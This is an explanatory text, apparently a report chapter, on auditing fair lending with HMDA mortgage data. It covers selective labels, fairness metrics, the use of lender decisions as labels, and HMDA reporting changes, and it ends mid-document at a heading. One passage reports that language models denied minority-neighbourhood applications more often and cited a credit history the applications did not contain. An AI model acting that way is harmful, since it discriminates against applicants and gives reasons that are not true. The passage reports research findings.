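Payment records exist only for people who got a loan. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It affects equal error rates most, because calculating that measure requires knowing how many denied applicants would have repaid.

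Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A it approves 700, of whom 35 default, and in group B it approves 800, of whom 40 default. The share of creditworthy applicants it approved is

approved who repaid / (approved who repaid + denied who would have repaid)

The lender approved 69% of group A's creditworthy applicants (665 of 965) if all 300 denied applicants would have repaid, and 100% if none would have. For group B, the range is 79% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, the data do not show whether the lender denied creditworthy applicants more often in group A or group B.

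Assuming a default rate for denied applicants narrows the range of possible answers. If 15% of denied applicants in both groups would have defaulted, the lender approved 72% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 82% in group B. For the two shares to be equal, the default rate among denied applicants would have to be about 50% in group A, compared with 15% in group B. Readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

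Researchers often estimate default risk from approved loans and apply the estimate to denied applicants. This assumes that a denied applicant would have repaid as often as an approved one with the same recorded characteristics. Lenders know more about applicants than the file contains, so the people they denied may be riskier than their records suggest. However, applicants denied because of their race may be no riskier than their records suggest.

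### Matching HMDA loans to payment records

*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a Philadelphia Fed working paper, links the confidential HMDA file to McDash, a commercial database of monthly payment records from the companies that collect mortgage payments. McDash does not record the borrower's race. The two sources share no identifier, so the researchers matched loans on origination date, amount, ZIP code, lien, purpose, loan type and occupancy. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 or more days behind within 24 months.

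Matching McDash to HMDA loses many loans. McDash covers about two-thirds of the servicing market, and depending on the year, only 47% to 67% of its loans matched exactly one HMDA record, so unique matches cover roughly 31% to 45% of the market. The full matched sample had 74.0 million loans from 2004 to 2021, and limits on loan terms, credit scores, incomes and loan amounts cut it to 39.3 million.

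The remaining borrowers differ from applicants as a whole. Black applicants made 9.0% of the applications in the study but received 6.6% of the matched loans, partly because lenders denied them more often. The median credit score is 694 for Black borrowers in the matched data and 678 for all Black applicants. According to the notes to the Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer*, an online companion to the paper, McDash does not necessarily represent the whole market.

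An auditor without access to the confidential file can try a smaller version of this match. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) matched HMDA data to the public loan records of Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders. They kept 30-year fixed-rate loans that matched uniquely on five fields, which left 16,250 loans made in 2018. Only 9,195 had a borrower recorded simply as male or female. Among these borrowers, 6.9% of the women and 6.8% of the men defaulted.

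Fang and colleagues then trained a model on these loans, treating repayment as approval and default as rejection. They found that women the model rejected would have to improve their finances more than rejected men to gain approval. But lenders had approved everyone in the sample, so the result applies only to how the model sorts actual borrowers, not to people whom lenders turned away.

Lenders' own files have the opposite weakness. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online platform for personal loans using all the risk variables that the lender used to estimate default, but it relied on BISG estimates of applicants' race because their stated race was not available.

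### Six definitions and their differing verdicts

Elzayn and colleagues tested six definitions of fairness. One of them, equalized odds, combines equality of opportunity, which concerns people who repaid, with "equality of goodwill", which concerns people who defaulted. For both parts, and for the marginal outcome test, they used repeat applicants, whom they identified by grouping nearly identical applications. A person whom one lender approved and another denied must be close to the cutoff, and if that person took the loan, the payment record shows whether they repaid it.

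The sixth definition, representativeness, compares a group's share of approved applicants with its share of the applicants that a default model ranks as safest. The table compares Black with White applicants.

| Measure | Finding | Group at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Lenders denied Black applicants more often in every state | Black |
| Conditional statistical parity | Black applicants had a higher denial rate under every set of controls | Black |
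| Equality of opportunity | Among those who repaid, Black applicants were 6 points less likely to have had every application approved | Black |
| Equality of goodwill | Among those who defaulted, about 15% of each group had had every application approved | Neither |
| Predictive parity | Black borrowers' default rate was 2 to 13 points higher, depending on the year | Disputed |
| Marginal outcome test | Black borrowers near the cutoff defaulted more often | White |
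| Representativeness | Black applicants were a slightly larger share of approvals than their predicted risk implied | White |

Predictive parity is "disputed" because the same difference in default rates supports two interpretations. Over the whole period, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of White borrowers in the matched data defaulted. Elzayn and colleagues count this as a worse outcome for Black borrowers, who bear the cost of default. Someone testing lenders for bias might read it as a sign that they were more lenient to Black applicants. Infra-marginality undermines the second interpretation, because default rates would differ even under a single lending standard if the groups' risks differed.

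Conditional statistical parity, the measure auditors use most, gave the least stable estimates. They differed by a factor of more than six, depending on the model's controls and flexibility. The gap shrank as the researchers added controls, and again when they added the property's county. But controlling for location can also hide redlining, so the smallest estimate is not necessarily the best.

Black borrowers also defaulted more often than White borrowers at every credit score. A default model that left out race similarly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Both the credit score and the model therefore favored Black applicants by the calibration standard, although both can still disadvantage individuals they rank wrongly.

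Similarly, states with a larger raw gap tended to have a larger gap in default rates (a correlation of 0.66) but to look more lenient to Black borrowers on the marginal outcome test (a correlation of −0.41). Missouri did worse than ten other states on all six measures. No state ranked among the best ten on every measure.

### How far the marginal test can be trusted

Elzayn and colleagues compared these results with those of a hypothetical lender that approves everyone below a single level of default risk, regardless of race. This lender would pass the marginal outcome test but generally fail equality of goodwill. They found the reverse in the data and concluded that lenders' decisions are inconsistent with a rule based only on default risk.

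The proof assumes that every lender uses the same cutoff, but real lenders use different ones. Suppose a strict lender approves applicants with a default risk below 5% and a lenient one approves those below 10%. Applicants to both with a risk between 5% and 10% get one approval and one denial. If the Black applicants in that band have an average risk of 8% and the White applicants 6.5%, the Black borrowers will default more often, even though both lenders ignored race. The test therefore still has the problem of infra-marginality within the band.

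The researchers offer other explanations for the higher default rate. Lenders may have tried to approve more minority borrowers, their risk models may underestimate Black applicants' risk as the researchers' own model did, or lenders may consider a loan's profit as well as its risk. The pandemic also affects the state comparisons, which use applications from 2018 to 2021, because gaps in default widened sharply in 2020. A lender that approved a loan in 2019 could not have foreseen which borrowers would lose their jobs.

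The two tests of equalized odds leave out anyone whom every lender refused, because they have no loan to repay or default on. If every lender denied many of the same creditworthy Black applicants, the 6-point gap would understate the problem. Small samples also make the state figures noisy. The researchers report a state's figure when it has as few as five qualifying borrowers, and with five borrowers a single default moves the rate by 20 points.

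### When the lender's decision becomes the right answer

Researchers usually score a machine-learning model against the same label it learns to predict. With HMDA data, that label is nearly always the lender's decision. For example, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses "Loan Denied" in the 2021 data as the outcome to predict.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and in both groups 80 would repay and 20 would default. The lender approves all the future repayers in group B. In group A it denies 20 of them because of their race. A model then copies the lender perfectly. A confusion matrix, which counts a model's decisions against the answers taken as correct, looks like this when the lender's decisions are those answers:

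| Model's decision | Group A: lender approved | Group A: lender denied | Group B: lender approved | Group B: lender denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The model makes no errors in either group, so its error rates are equal and it scores as perfectly fair. The matrix changes when repayment is the right answer:

| Model's decision | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
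|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 60 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Deny | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The model now approves 75% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 100% in group B.

A better model would score worse against the lender's decisions. If it approved exactly the 160 people who would repay, it would approve 20 of the 40 applicants the lender denied in group A and none of the 20 denied in group B. Its error rates on denied applicants would be 50% and 0%, and its accuracy would be 90%, compared with 100% for a model that copied the lender. A researcher who treated the lender's decisions as correct would reject the fairer model for its unequal error rates and lower accuracy.

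Statistical parity still detects the 20-point gap in denial rates because it does not use a label. Predictive parity does not detect the bias even with payment records, because no approved borrower in either group defaults.

*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (Tenev, 2024) showed that a model can reproduce bias even when its inputs exclude the applicant's group. Tenev took 2.07 million applications for conventional home-purchase loans from the 2018 data and randomly changed approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled. Tenev then trained a model on the altered decisions, using credit score, income, location and other standard inputs but not ethnicity.

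| | Hispanic denial rate | Denial rate of other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Altered decisions used for training | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Model's decisions | 17.3% | 6.4% |

The model reproduced nearly four-fifths of the added gap. Its inputs, which did not include ethnicity, fully explained its decisions, so an auditor who held those inputs constant would have found no adjusted gap. Tenev warns against concluding from this that the model or the earlier decisions were unbiased.

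Methods for removing the bias only partly worked. One trained a model with ethnicity as an input, made two predictions for each applicant, as if Hispanic and as if not, and used the more favorable one. This cut the Hispanic denial rate to 13.6%. In a second experiment, Tenev placed the false denials in the most heavily Hispanic neighborhoods, and the same method failed to remove about two-thirds of those imposed on Hispanic applicants. The right correction therefore depends on how lenders discriminated, and the decisions alone are not enough to determine that. Tenev could measure success only because the original decisions were available for comparison, and those may also be biased.

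### What the label stands for in three studies

Ghoba and Colaner (2021), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, trained models on 2019 home-purchase applications, using the lender's decision as the label for approval. Lenders had approved 89.8% of the White applicants and 76.7% of the Black applicants. Ghoba and Colaner acknowledge that evaluating fairness in mortgage lending requires payment records and credit scores.

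One study paired 339,849 of the 362,652 Black applications with a White application in the same classes of income, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and other fields. It then measured how much a model's predicted chance of approval differed within each pair. For one type of model, the average difference was 3.7 percentage points when race was an input and 0.4 points when it was not.

The drop is nearly automatic, because any model without race as an input gives nearly the same prediction to two people with nearly the same inputs. Tenev's biased model would therefore also do well on this test. Ghoba and Colaner went further and randomly swapped the two decisions within training pairs, which they say removes all racial bias from the data. But if lenders denied 25% of Black applicants and 15% of White applicants in some class, swapping leaves both rates at about 20%. The extra denials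 remain in the data, spread across both groups, so a model trained on it denies too many applicants in both.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, proposed a measure that ranks applicants by the model's error on each one and checks whether the errors of two groups accumulate in the same way along the ranking. They tested it on 446,902 applications filed in New York State in 2017, of which lenders denied 18.4%. The error is the distance between the model's predicted chance of denial and the lender's actual decision, so a model that copied a biased lender perfectly would have no errors and pass.

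The paper's statistical test rejected fairness for all four models, but this does not necessarily mean that the models treated anyone unfairly. Figures in the paper imply that lenders denied about 31% of minority applicants and 17% of the majority. Suppose a model gives every minority applicant a 31% chance of denial and everyone else 17%, which is right on average for both groups. Its average error is still 0.43 for the minority and 0.28 for the majority, because decisions are harder to predict when the chance of denial is closer to 50%. In a sample this large, the test could reject fairness for that reason alone.

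The fairness score can rise when predictions for a small minority group become less reliable. Atif and Giudici showed this in a simulation where they made predictions less reliable for a minority that made up 10% of applicants. The score rose for all four models, in one case from 0.59 to 0.72, which indicated greater fairness. The statistical test detected the loss of reliability, and they advise using the score and the test together. The same caution applies to the New York sample, where 9.4% of applicants were from the minority group.

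Agarwal and colleagues used a label further removed from repayment, the lender's stated reason for denial. They started with 185,957 applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas and kept the 42,436 that met their conditions, including that the lender had denied the loan. They call the lenders' reason codes the "ground truth", although lenders often fill them in incompletely.

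Because the study sampled only denied applications, it cannot show how accurate the models' decisions were. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, approved 45% of the denied applications from mostly Hispanic neighborhoods in New York. Only payment records could show whether the model was too lenient or the lenders had been too strict.

The main finding is that three of the four models denied an application more often in the version with a minority neighborhood. This comparison avoids the problem because it needs no label. But the size of the gap applies only to people lenders had already refused, and it could be smaller among ordinary applicants, many of whom any lender would approve.

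One finding about denial reasons also does not depend on the lenders' reason codes. A language model adapted for finance was given two versions of Georgia applications, one with a mostly Black neighborhood and one with a mostly White neighborhood. Among applications it denied in both versions, it cited credit history in 52.6% of cases when the neighborhood was mostly Black and 45.9% when it was mostly White, even though the applications included no credit history.

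## What changed in HMDA reporting, and when

The studies in the previous section used files for 2017 to 2023. Those files differ partly because regulators have repeatedly changed the fields lenders fill in, the list of lenders that must report, and the map used to locate each property. Some of these changes move a denial rate or a gap between groups even if no lender changes how it treats applicants. The largest change came in 2018, when the number of data points (items of information on each application) rose from 21 to 48, according to *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

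The table gives the first year of data that each change affects. The last column assumes that lenders' decisions stay the same.

| Data year | Change | Statistic it moves | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Separate ethnicity question, several races allowed | Black–White raw gap, sorting by race alone | Down |
| 2004 | Lenders report the price of high-cost loans | Share of high-priced loans by race | Available for the first time |
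| 2009 (from October) | New benchmark for the price | Share of high-priced loans | Up or down, depending on market rates |
| 2018 | DTI, CLTV and age added | Adjusted Black–White gap | Down |
| 2018 | Lenders report the price of nearly all loans | Share of loans with a reported price | Up |
| 2018 | Cash-out refinancing gets its own code | Raw gap for the remaining refinancing loans | Down |
| 2018 | Larger lenders must report credit lines | Denial rate across all records | Up |
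| 2018 | Partial exemption for smaller lenders | Records with DTI and CLTV | Down, most in rural areas |
| 2020 | Closed-end threshold rises from 25 loans to 100 | Number of small lenders | Down, then up again from 2023 |
| 2022 | Credit-line threshold falls from 500 to 200 | Number of credit-line records | Up |
| 2022 | New census tracts and tract statistics | Share of lending in mostly minority tracts | Up |
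| 2024 | New metropolitan areas | Denial rates and gaps by metropolitan area | Either way |
| 2024 | New county units in Connecticut | Records that match the old county and tract codes | Down |

### Fields before 2018

Through 2003, lenders recorded race and national origin with a single code, and "Hispanic" was one of the choices. The Federal Reserve, which wrote Regulation C at the time, split the question in two starting with the 2004 data. Applicants now say separately whether they are Hispanic or Latino, and they may give up to five races. As a result, an auditor who sorts the newer data by race alone counts Hispanic applicants who give their race as White in the White group.

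Suppose lenders deny 10% of 8,000 non-Hispanic White applicants, 15% of 1,000 Hispanic applicants who are White, and 20% of 2,000 Black applicants. In the 2003 file, the Black–White gap would be 10 points. In the 2004 file, the White group would include the Hispanic applicants, so its denial rate would be 10.6% (950 of 9,000) and the gap would fall to 9.4 points. Hispanic applicants who answer only the ethnicity question would also increase the number of records with no race. Using both questions to define non-Hispanic White applicants avoids both effects.

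In 2004, lenders also began marking manufactured homes, reporting lien status for applications, and reporting the preapproval requests they denied. Auditors can therefore exclude manufactured homes only from 2004 on. Lenders deny applications for these homes unusually often, so a series that starts excluding them that year will show an artificial drop in the denial rate.

The 2004 rules also gave auditors their first measure of price, the rate spread. This was the difference between a loan's annual percentage rate (APR), its yearly cost including fees, and the yield on a Treasury security of similar maturity. Lenders reported the spread only if it was at least 3 percentage points on a first lien or 5 points on a second. Researchers treated any loan with a reported spread as high-priced and compared the share of such loans between groups.

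In October 2009 the benchmark became the average prime offer rate (APOR), an estimate of the APR that lenders offer low-risk borrowers. The cutoffs became 1.5 points for first liens and 3.5 for second liens. For a first lien, the two rules count a loan as high-priced when

old rule: APR ≥ Treasury yield + 3

new rule: APR ≥ APOR + 1.5

The new rule therefore classifies more loans as high-priced when the APOR is less than 1.5 points above the Treasury yield, and fewer when the gap is larger. With a Treasury yield of 4% and an APOR of 5%, the cutoff falls from 7% to 6.5%, so a loan at 6.7% becomes high-priced. With a Treasury yield of 3% and the same APOR, the cutoff rises from 6% to 6.5%, so a loan at 6.2% is no longer high-priced. The 2009 file includes loans reported under both rules, because the new one applied to applications taken from October 1.

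### The 2018 expansion

The Dodd-Frank Act required 13 new data points, among them age, credit score, property value and loan term. According to Liu and colleagues, the CFPB added 14 more under a power the Act gave it, including DTI, CLTV, the automated underwriting result, the interest rate and mandatory reporting of denial reasons. The CFPB could drop its own additions by amending its rule, but not the 13 that Congress wrote into law.

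The 2018 change mainly affects the adjusted gap that an auditor estimates. A regression on the 2017 public file can control for income, loan amount and location, but not DTI or CLTV. The 2018 file includes both, and adding them will usually shrink the Black–White gap, as adding DTI did for García and Garriga. If a chart switches to the fuller model in 2018, the drop caused by the added controls would look like progress.

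There is a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (2020) reports that, because the new fields required lenders to rebuild their systems, the bureau said in December 2017 that it did not intend to make them refile 2018 data unless the errors were material. Other bank regulators issued similar statements. If the first year of DTI and CLTV values contains more errors than later years, controlling for them will account for less of the difference in applicants' finances in 2018, and the adjusted Black–White gap will be somewhat too large compared with 2019.

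Several older fields also changed in ways that can break a script:

- **Rate spread.** Lenders now report it for most loans, whatever the price. Anyone who still counts every loan with a reported spread as high-priced will find that nearly all loans became high-priced in 2018.
- **Loan purpose.** Refinancing had one code, and now a loan that lets the owner take out cash has its own. An auditor who compares all refinancing in 2017 with only the loans without cash taken out in 2018 will see fewer loans and, if the pattern in Popick's data holds, a smaller raw gap.
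- **Race and ethnicity.** The detailed categories have codes of their own, so a filter that looks only for the general code for "Asian" in the original fields will undercount Asian applicants.
- **Occupancy.** The old category for homes the owner does not live in became two, second residences and investment properties.
- **Loan amount.** The public file gave it in thousands of dollars until 2017 and now gives it in dollars, rounded for privacy. The nurse's loan would be 216 in the first format and 215000 in the second.
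- **Lender identifier.** A 20-character Legal Entity Identifier replaced the old respondent number. Without a table that links the two, every lender seems to disappear after 2017 and a new set seems to arrive.

The set of reportable loans also changed. Lenders stopped reporting home-improvement loans not secured by a home and began reporting consumer loans secured by a home for any purpose, such as paying tuition. If lenders had denied unsecured home-improvement loans more often than secured ones, this change alone would lower the denial rate for home-improvement loans in 2018.

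### Which lenders report

Regulation C has long exempted the smallest lenders from HMDA reporting. According to GAO, the main grounds for full exemption are low loan volume, small assets (for banks and credit unions), and having no office in a metropolitan area. The CFPB estimated that 58% of lenders making closed-end mortgages (fixed sums repaid on a schedule) were fully exempt in 2018. Because most exempt lenders are very small, HMDA still captured 88% of closed-end loans.

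Before 2017, a bank that met the other tests could have to report after making a single home-purchase or refinancing loan. The CFPB's 2015 rule set a minimum of 25 closed-end loans in each of the two preceding years. A version of this test applied to banks and credit unions for 2017 data, and the full rule took effect in 2018. Mortgage companies had previously had to report only if they made about 100 loans a year or had $10 million in assets, so the new test removed small banks and added some small mortgage companies.

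Because of the two-year test, lenders can stop reporting a year or more after their lending falls. A lender that made 40 closed-end loans in 2021, 30 in 2022 and 10 in 2023 had to report its 2023 loans, because it met the threshold in both earlier years. It then had no duty to report closed-end loans for 2024 or 2025, however many it made. When lending slumps, some lenders therefore stop reporting one or two years later, which can account for part of the drop in their recorded applications.

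The CFPB's 2020 rule raised the closed-end threshold to 100 loans, effective July 1 of that year. Lenders it newly excluded could still report for 2020, but only if they reported the full year. NCRC and other groups sued. According to *CFPB Amends Closed-End Mortgage Loans Threshold*, a post on the compliance blog Compliance Cohort, they argued that the rule deprived some communities of data that had helped uncover redlining. On September 23, 2022, the federal district court in Washington, D.C., struck down the closed-end increase, calling the CFPB's justification for it "arbitrary and capricious".

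The CFPB confirmed in *Changes to HMDA's closed-end loan reporting threshold* that the threshold went back to 25. That December it corrected the text of Regulation C with a technical amendment, *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C); Judicial Vacatur of Coverage Threshold* (2022). Lenders could not easily recreate records they had not kept, so the CFPB said it did not intend to act against lenders between the two thresholds for failing to report closed-end data from 2020, 2021 or 2022, as quoted in Reg Report's *CFPB not prioritizing, just yet, enforcement of restored 25-loan HMDA reporting threshold* (2022). The 2023 file is the first since 2019 in which an auditor should expect to find these lenders.

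The national denial rate barely changes when small lenders stop reporting. The CFPB estimated that about 4,860 institutions reported 6.3 million closed-end loans for 2018. If 1,500 of them, with 60 loans each, had not reported, the data would have lost 90,000 loans, or 1.4%.

A statistic that gives every lender equal weight would change much more. Suppose those 1,500 small lenders lack race on 3% of their records and the other 3,360 lack it on 9%. The average across lenders would rise from 7.1% to 9% when the small ones stop reporting. The CFPB's averages for missing race in 2018 to 2022 weight lenders equally and cover years before and after the threshold changed, so the new threshold may explain part of any movement in them. It can also affect local audits, since a few small banks may do much of the lending in a rural county.

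### Credit lines

Reporting of home-equity lines of credit was optional until 2018. The 2015 rule would have required it from lenders that opened at least 100 lines in each of the two preceding years. Before the rule took effect, the CFPB raised the threshold to 500 for 2018 and 2019, and it later extended that threshold through 2021. Since January 1, 2022, the threshold has been 200. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues Technical HMDA Rule for Closed-End Loan Threshold* (2022) noted that the 2022 ruling did not change this threshold.

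Liu and colleagues found about 2.33 million credit-line records from 1,029 institutions in 2018 and 2.17 million from 959 institutions in 2019. Only half of the 2.14 million applications in 2019 ended in an open line. Lenders generally deny credit lines more often than home-purchase loans. An auditor who pools all records will therefore see the denial rate jump in 2018, and will have to filter out credit lines before comparing 2018 with 2017.

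The filter became less reliable in 2022. The partial exemption covers credit lines at banks and credit unions that opened fewer than 500 in each of the two preceding years. When the reporting threshold was also 500, lenders that had to report their credit lines could not use the exemption for them. Now that the threshold is lower, a bank that opens 300 a year must report them but may omit the newer fields, including the flag that identifies a credit line. Some of the additional credit lines reported in 2022 may therefore have an "exempt" code where the flag should be.

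### What the partial exemption removed

President Trump signed the law that created the partial exemption on May 24, 2018, nearly five months into the first year of expanded data collection. The exemption lets an insured bank or credit union that made fewer than 500 closed-end loans in each of the two preceding years omit 26 of the 27 new data points for those loans, all except age. A bank loses the exemption if examiners rate its service to its community poorly enough, but GAO found no reporter with such ratings in 2018 or 2019. Mortgage companies cannot use the exemption.

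GAO measured how much data was lost to the exemption in the 2018 and 2019 files. In each year, lenders entered an exemption code in 3% of the new data GAO examined. In 2019, 2,494 lenders used at least one such code. These lenders were 45% of all reporters but made under 5% of the loans. GAO concluded that the exemption had little effect on data availability.

That conclusion rests on 15 of the 36 public fields that the exemption covered. GAO chose fields where lenders had to pick from a fixed list, so that a blank could not be confused with an exemption. The 15 fields do not include DTI, CLTV, property value or interest rate. The 3% figure therefore does not measure the loss in those four fields, though the loss there is probably similar, since a lender that claims the exemption has little reason to report only some of the exempt fields.

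The exemption also covers an older field, the rate spread. Before 2018 small banks had to report it for high-priced loans, but exempt banks no longer have to report it for any loan. The number of high-priced loans recorded at these banks can therefore fall to zero in 2018 even if loan prices stay the same.

The loss is much larger in some places. In 2019 the median census tract was missing 1.6% of the data, but a tenth of tracts were missing at least 10%, and one in a hundred at least 29%. Tracts outside metropolitan areas and tracts with little lending did worst:

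| Loans made in the tract, 2019 | Tracts missing about a tenth or more of the new data |
|---|---|
| 0–50 | 17.7% |
| 51–100 | 13.7% |
| 101–150 | 7.9% |
| More than 150 | 3.9% |

GAO also reported that the exemption did not disproportionately affect any racial group. The loss of new data in 2019 was small for every group, but it was more than twice as large for non-Hispanic White borrowers (3.3%) as for Black (1.4%) or Hispanic (1.3%) borrowers.

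An auditor who drops every record with an exemption code therefore loses a larger share of White applicants than of Black applicants. If the dropped applicants in both groups had denial rates 10 percentage points above the rest, dropping them would lower the White denial rate by about 0.3 points and the Black rate by 0.1, widening the gap by 0.2. In a rural tract missing 29% of its data, the same difference would lower the overall denial rate by 2.9 points.

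The loss could also grow, because many lenders that are allowed to omit the data still report it voluntarily. GAO estimated that at least 37% of lenders with this option for closed-end loans reported voluntarily in 2019, and that without them the share of missing data would have been 6%. In a subset of lenders that GAO could compare across 2018 and 2019, voluntary reporting fell from 60% to 56%. Some banks may have kept reporting in 2018 only because the law changed after they had set up their systems.

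GAO found 89 lenders that probably used the exemption codes improperly, since they took no deposits, and the CFPB was asking them to correct their filings. GAO could not determine whether 6% of reporters in 2019 qualified for the exemption, because eligibility depends on how many credit lines a lender opened and exempt lenders may omit the flag that identifies credit lines. It suggested that Congress require all reporters to include the flag.

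### Tracts, metropolitan areas and Connecticut

The Census Bureau redraws census tracts every ten years, splitting those that have grown and merging some that have shrunk. HMDA data used the 2010 tracts through 2021 and have used the 2020 tracts since 2022. The number of tracts in the 50 states and Washington, D.C., rose from about 73,000 to about 84,000. A tract code that exists in both sets may refer to a different area in each.

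Suppose a tract of 8,000 people, half of them minority residents, is split in 2022 into two tracts of 4,000, one 70% minority and the other 30%. Lenders receive 100 applications from the area each year, 30 of them from the part that becomes the 70% minority tract. The number of applications counted as coming from mostly minority tracts rises from zero in 2021 to 30 in 2022.

In 2022, regulators updated the statistics they attach to each census tract. The 2021 file used surveys from 2011–2015, while the 2022 file used the 2020 census and surveys from 2016–2020. The non-Hispanic White share of the population had fallen between the two periods, so more tracts were over 50% minority. The share of lending in these tracts, a standard statistic in redlining audits, therefore tends to rise in 2022 even if a lender makes the same loans in the same places.

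Metropolitan areas change on a different schedule. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that defines them, published new boundaries in July 2023, which have applied to HMDA data since 2024. The effect on a local gap in denial rates depends on which counties join or leave. In the invented market from the earlier sections, lenders deny 10% of 8,000 White applicants and 20% of 2,000 Black applicants. If the area gains a county with 2,000 White applicants and a denial rate of 20%, the White rate rises to 12% and the gap falls from 10 points to 8. Adding a county with a White denial rate below 10% would widen the gap if the Black rate stayed the same.

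New metropolitan boundaries also change which tracts count as low-income, because regulators compare a tract's income with the median for its metropolitan area. They also change which banks must report. A bank whose only offices are in a county that joins a metropolitan area loses its exemption for rural lenders, and a bank in a county that leaves one may gain the exemption.

Connecticut's eight counties no longer had governments, so the Census Bureau replaced them with the state's nine planning regions as county equivalents. The regions first appear in the 2024 HMDA data. A full tract code begins with the state and county codes, so every full tract code in Connecticut changed, although the tracts themselves stayed the same. If an auditor joins the 2023 and 2024 files by full tract code, no Connecticut records will match, and they may drop out of the analysis without warning.

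### What is pending

On March 13, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14393, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the CFPB to consider proposing three changes to Regulation C: a higher asset threshold for exempting smaller banks, the exclusion of inquiries, and disclosures that protect privacy and reduce lenders' costs. None of these changes can take effect without a rulemaking.

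The CFPB's *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* (2026) raised the asset threshold from $58 million to $59 million for 2026 to account for inflation. The order gives no new figure, but it defines "smaller banks" as those with assets under $100 billion. A threshold of $500 million would mostly remove lenders like those that claim the partial exemption, while one near $100 billion would remove all but the largest banks. Mortgage companies would stay in the file either way, so their share of recorded loans would rise. Places that depend on local banks would lose the most data.

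Trade groups also want the loan-count threshold raised. In *CFPB action needed to relieve smaller lenders from HMDA strain*, America's Credit Unions asked for a threshold of at least 500 closed-end loans instead of 25, arguing that small lenders' data add little value. The CFPB estimated in 2020 that about 3,250 of the 4,860 institutions reporting closed-end loans, or two-thirds, were banks and credit unions eligible for the partial exemption. Nearly all of these would stop reporting those loans under a 500-loan threshold, and mortgage companies with fewer than 500 loans would also stop reporting them. GAO's figures suggest the exemption-eligible banks and credit unions account for about 6% of the records. The CFPB would also have to justify the increase better than it justified the one the court rejected. After the order, America's Credit Unions joined other groups in urging the CFPB to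 make HMDA thresholds one of its priorities, as it reported in *CFPB should focus on HMDA, TRID relief*.

The order does not define an enquiry. HMDA already leaves out calls like the nurse's first one, so the effect depends on what else the CFPB counts as an enquiry. If the exclusion covered preapproval requests, or applications that lenders turn down early, recorded denials and denial rates would both fall.

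Stronger privacy protection would probably remove or coarsen some public fields, which would move adjusted gaps measured from the public file back toward the raw gaps. The CFPB could also cut lenders' costs by dropping the data points it added at its own discretion, including DTI and CLTV. It asked for comments on those data points in 2019, but they are still required.

The order also asks regulators to consider a policy that discourages fines for violations of consumer financial laws unless they are willful, knowing or reckless. Such a policy would still allow a fine like Freedom Mortgage's first, for intentionally misreporting HMDA data, but might discourage one like its second, for errors the CFPB blamed on poor compliance management.

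The CFPB does not appear to have proposed any HMDA amendment under the order as of early December 2026. In February, before the order, it asked in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) to extend the existing data collection. Its July request for public comment under the order covered closing disclosures, the right to cancel a loan and reverse mortgages, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Issues RFI on TRID Rule, Rescission and Reverse Mortgages* (2026).

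The rulemaking agenda that the CFPB released that month lists no HMDA rule either, but this is weak evidence about its plans because the agenda covers developments only through January 13, two months before the order (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). One item on the agenda would indirectly affect HMDA pricing data. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law-firm blog, the CFPB is considering a backup method for calculating the APOR in case it fails to publish its weekly tables, which lenders need to work out the rate spreads they report.

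## Comparing years without mistaking a reporting change for a trend

The gap in denial rates between Black and White applicants can change from one year to the next because lenders change how they make decisions, different people apply, or regulators change what lenders report. A chart of yearly gaps combines these effects. An auditor can remove most of the effect of reporting changes by taking the steps below in order, and can then separate changes in who applied from changes in how lenders treated applicants.

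### State the question and choose the years

The changes an auditor should remove when comparing years depend on the question. Suppose Black applicants move from strict lenders to lenient ones while every lender keeps its standards. The auditor should remove the effect of this move when asking whether underwriters became more even-handed, but keep it when asking whether Black applicants found it easier to get a mortgage. In both cases, the auditor should remove the effect of a new reporting rule.

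The simplest protection is to choose years with few rule changes.

| Years | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2016 | Race and ethnicity questions, lender identifiers, most fields | Price benchmark (2009), census tracts (2012) |
| 2018–2019 | Fields, tracts, reporting thresholds | None of the main rules |
| 2018–2021 | Fields, tracts | Closed-end threshold (2020) |
| 2023–2025 | Fields, tracts, reporting thresholds | Metropolitan areas and Connecticut codes (2024) |

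Elzayn and colleagues started their series in 2004 because the race and ethnicity categories changed that year. Census tract statistics change in other years. The Philadelphia Fed's *Home Mortgage Explorer*, an online tool that charts lending by place and year, matches the 2010 and 2011 HMDA files to the 2000 census and switches to newer surveys in 2012, 2017 and 2022, according to its notes on method. A tract's recorded income can therefore jump in those years even if nothing in the tract has changed.

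A study of a longer period should mark reporting changes on its charts and measure their effect by applying the new rule to the old file. For the 2020 threshold, an auditor can delete from the 2019 file every lender that made fewer than 100 closed-end loans in 2017 or 2018, then recalculate the gap. Lenders' decisions are the same in both versions, so the difference between the two gaps is the effect of the rule. If a rule added records, as it did for credit lines in 2018, the auditor deletes the added records from the later file instead.

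### Reduce every field to categories that all the years share

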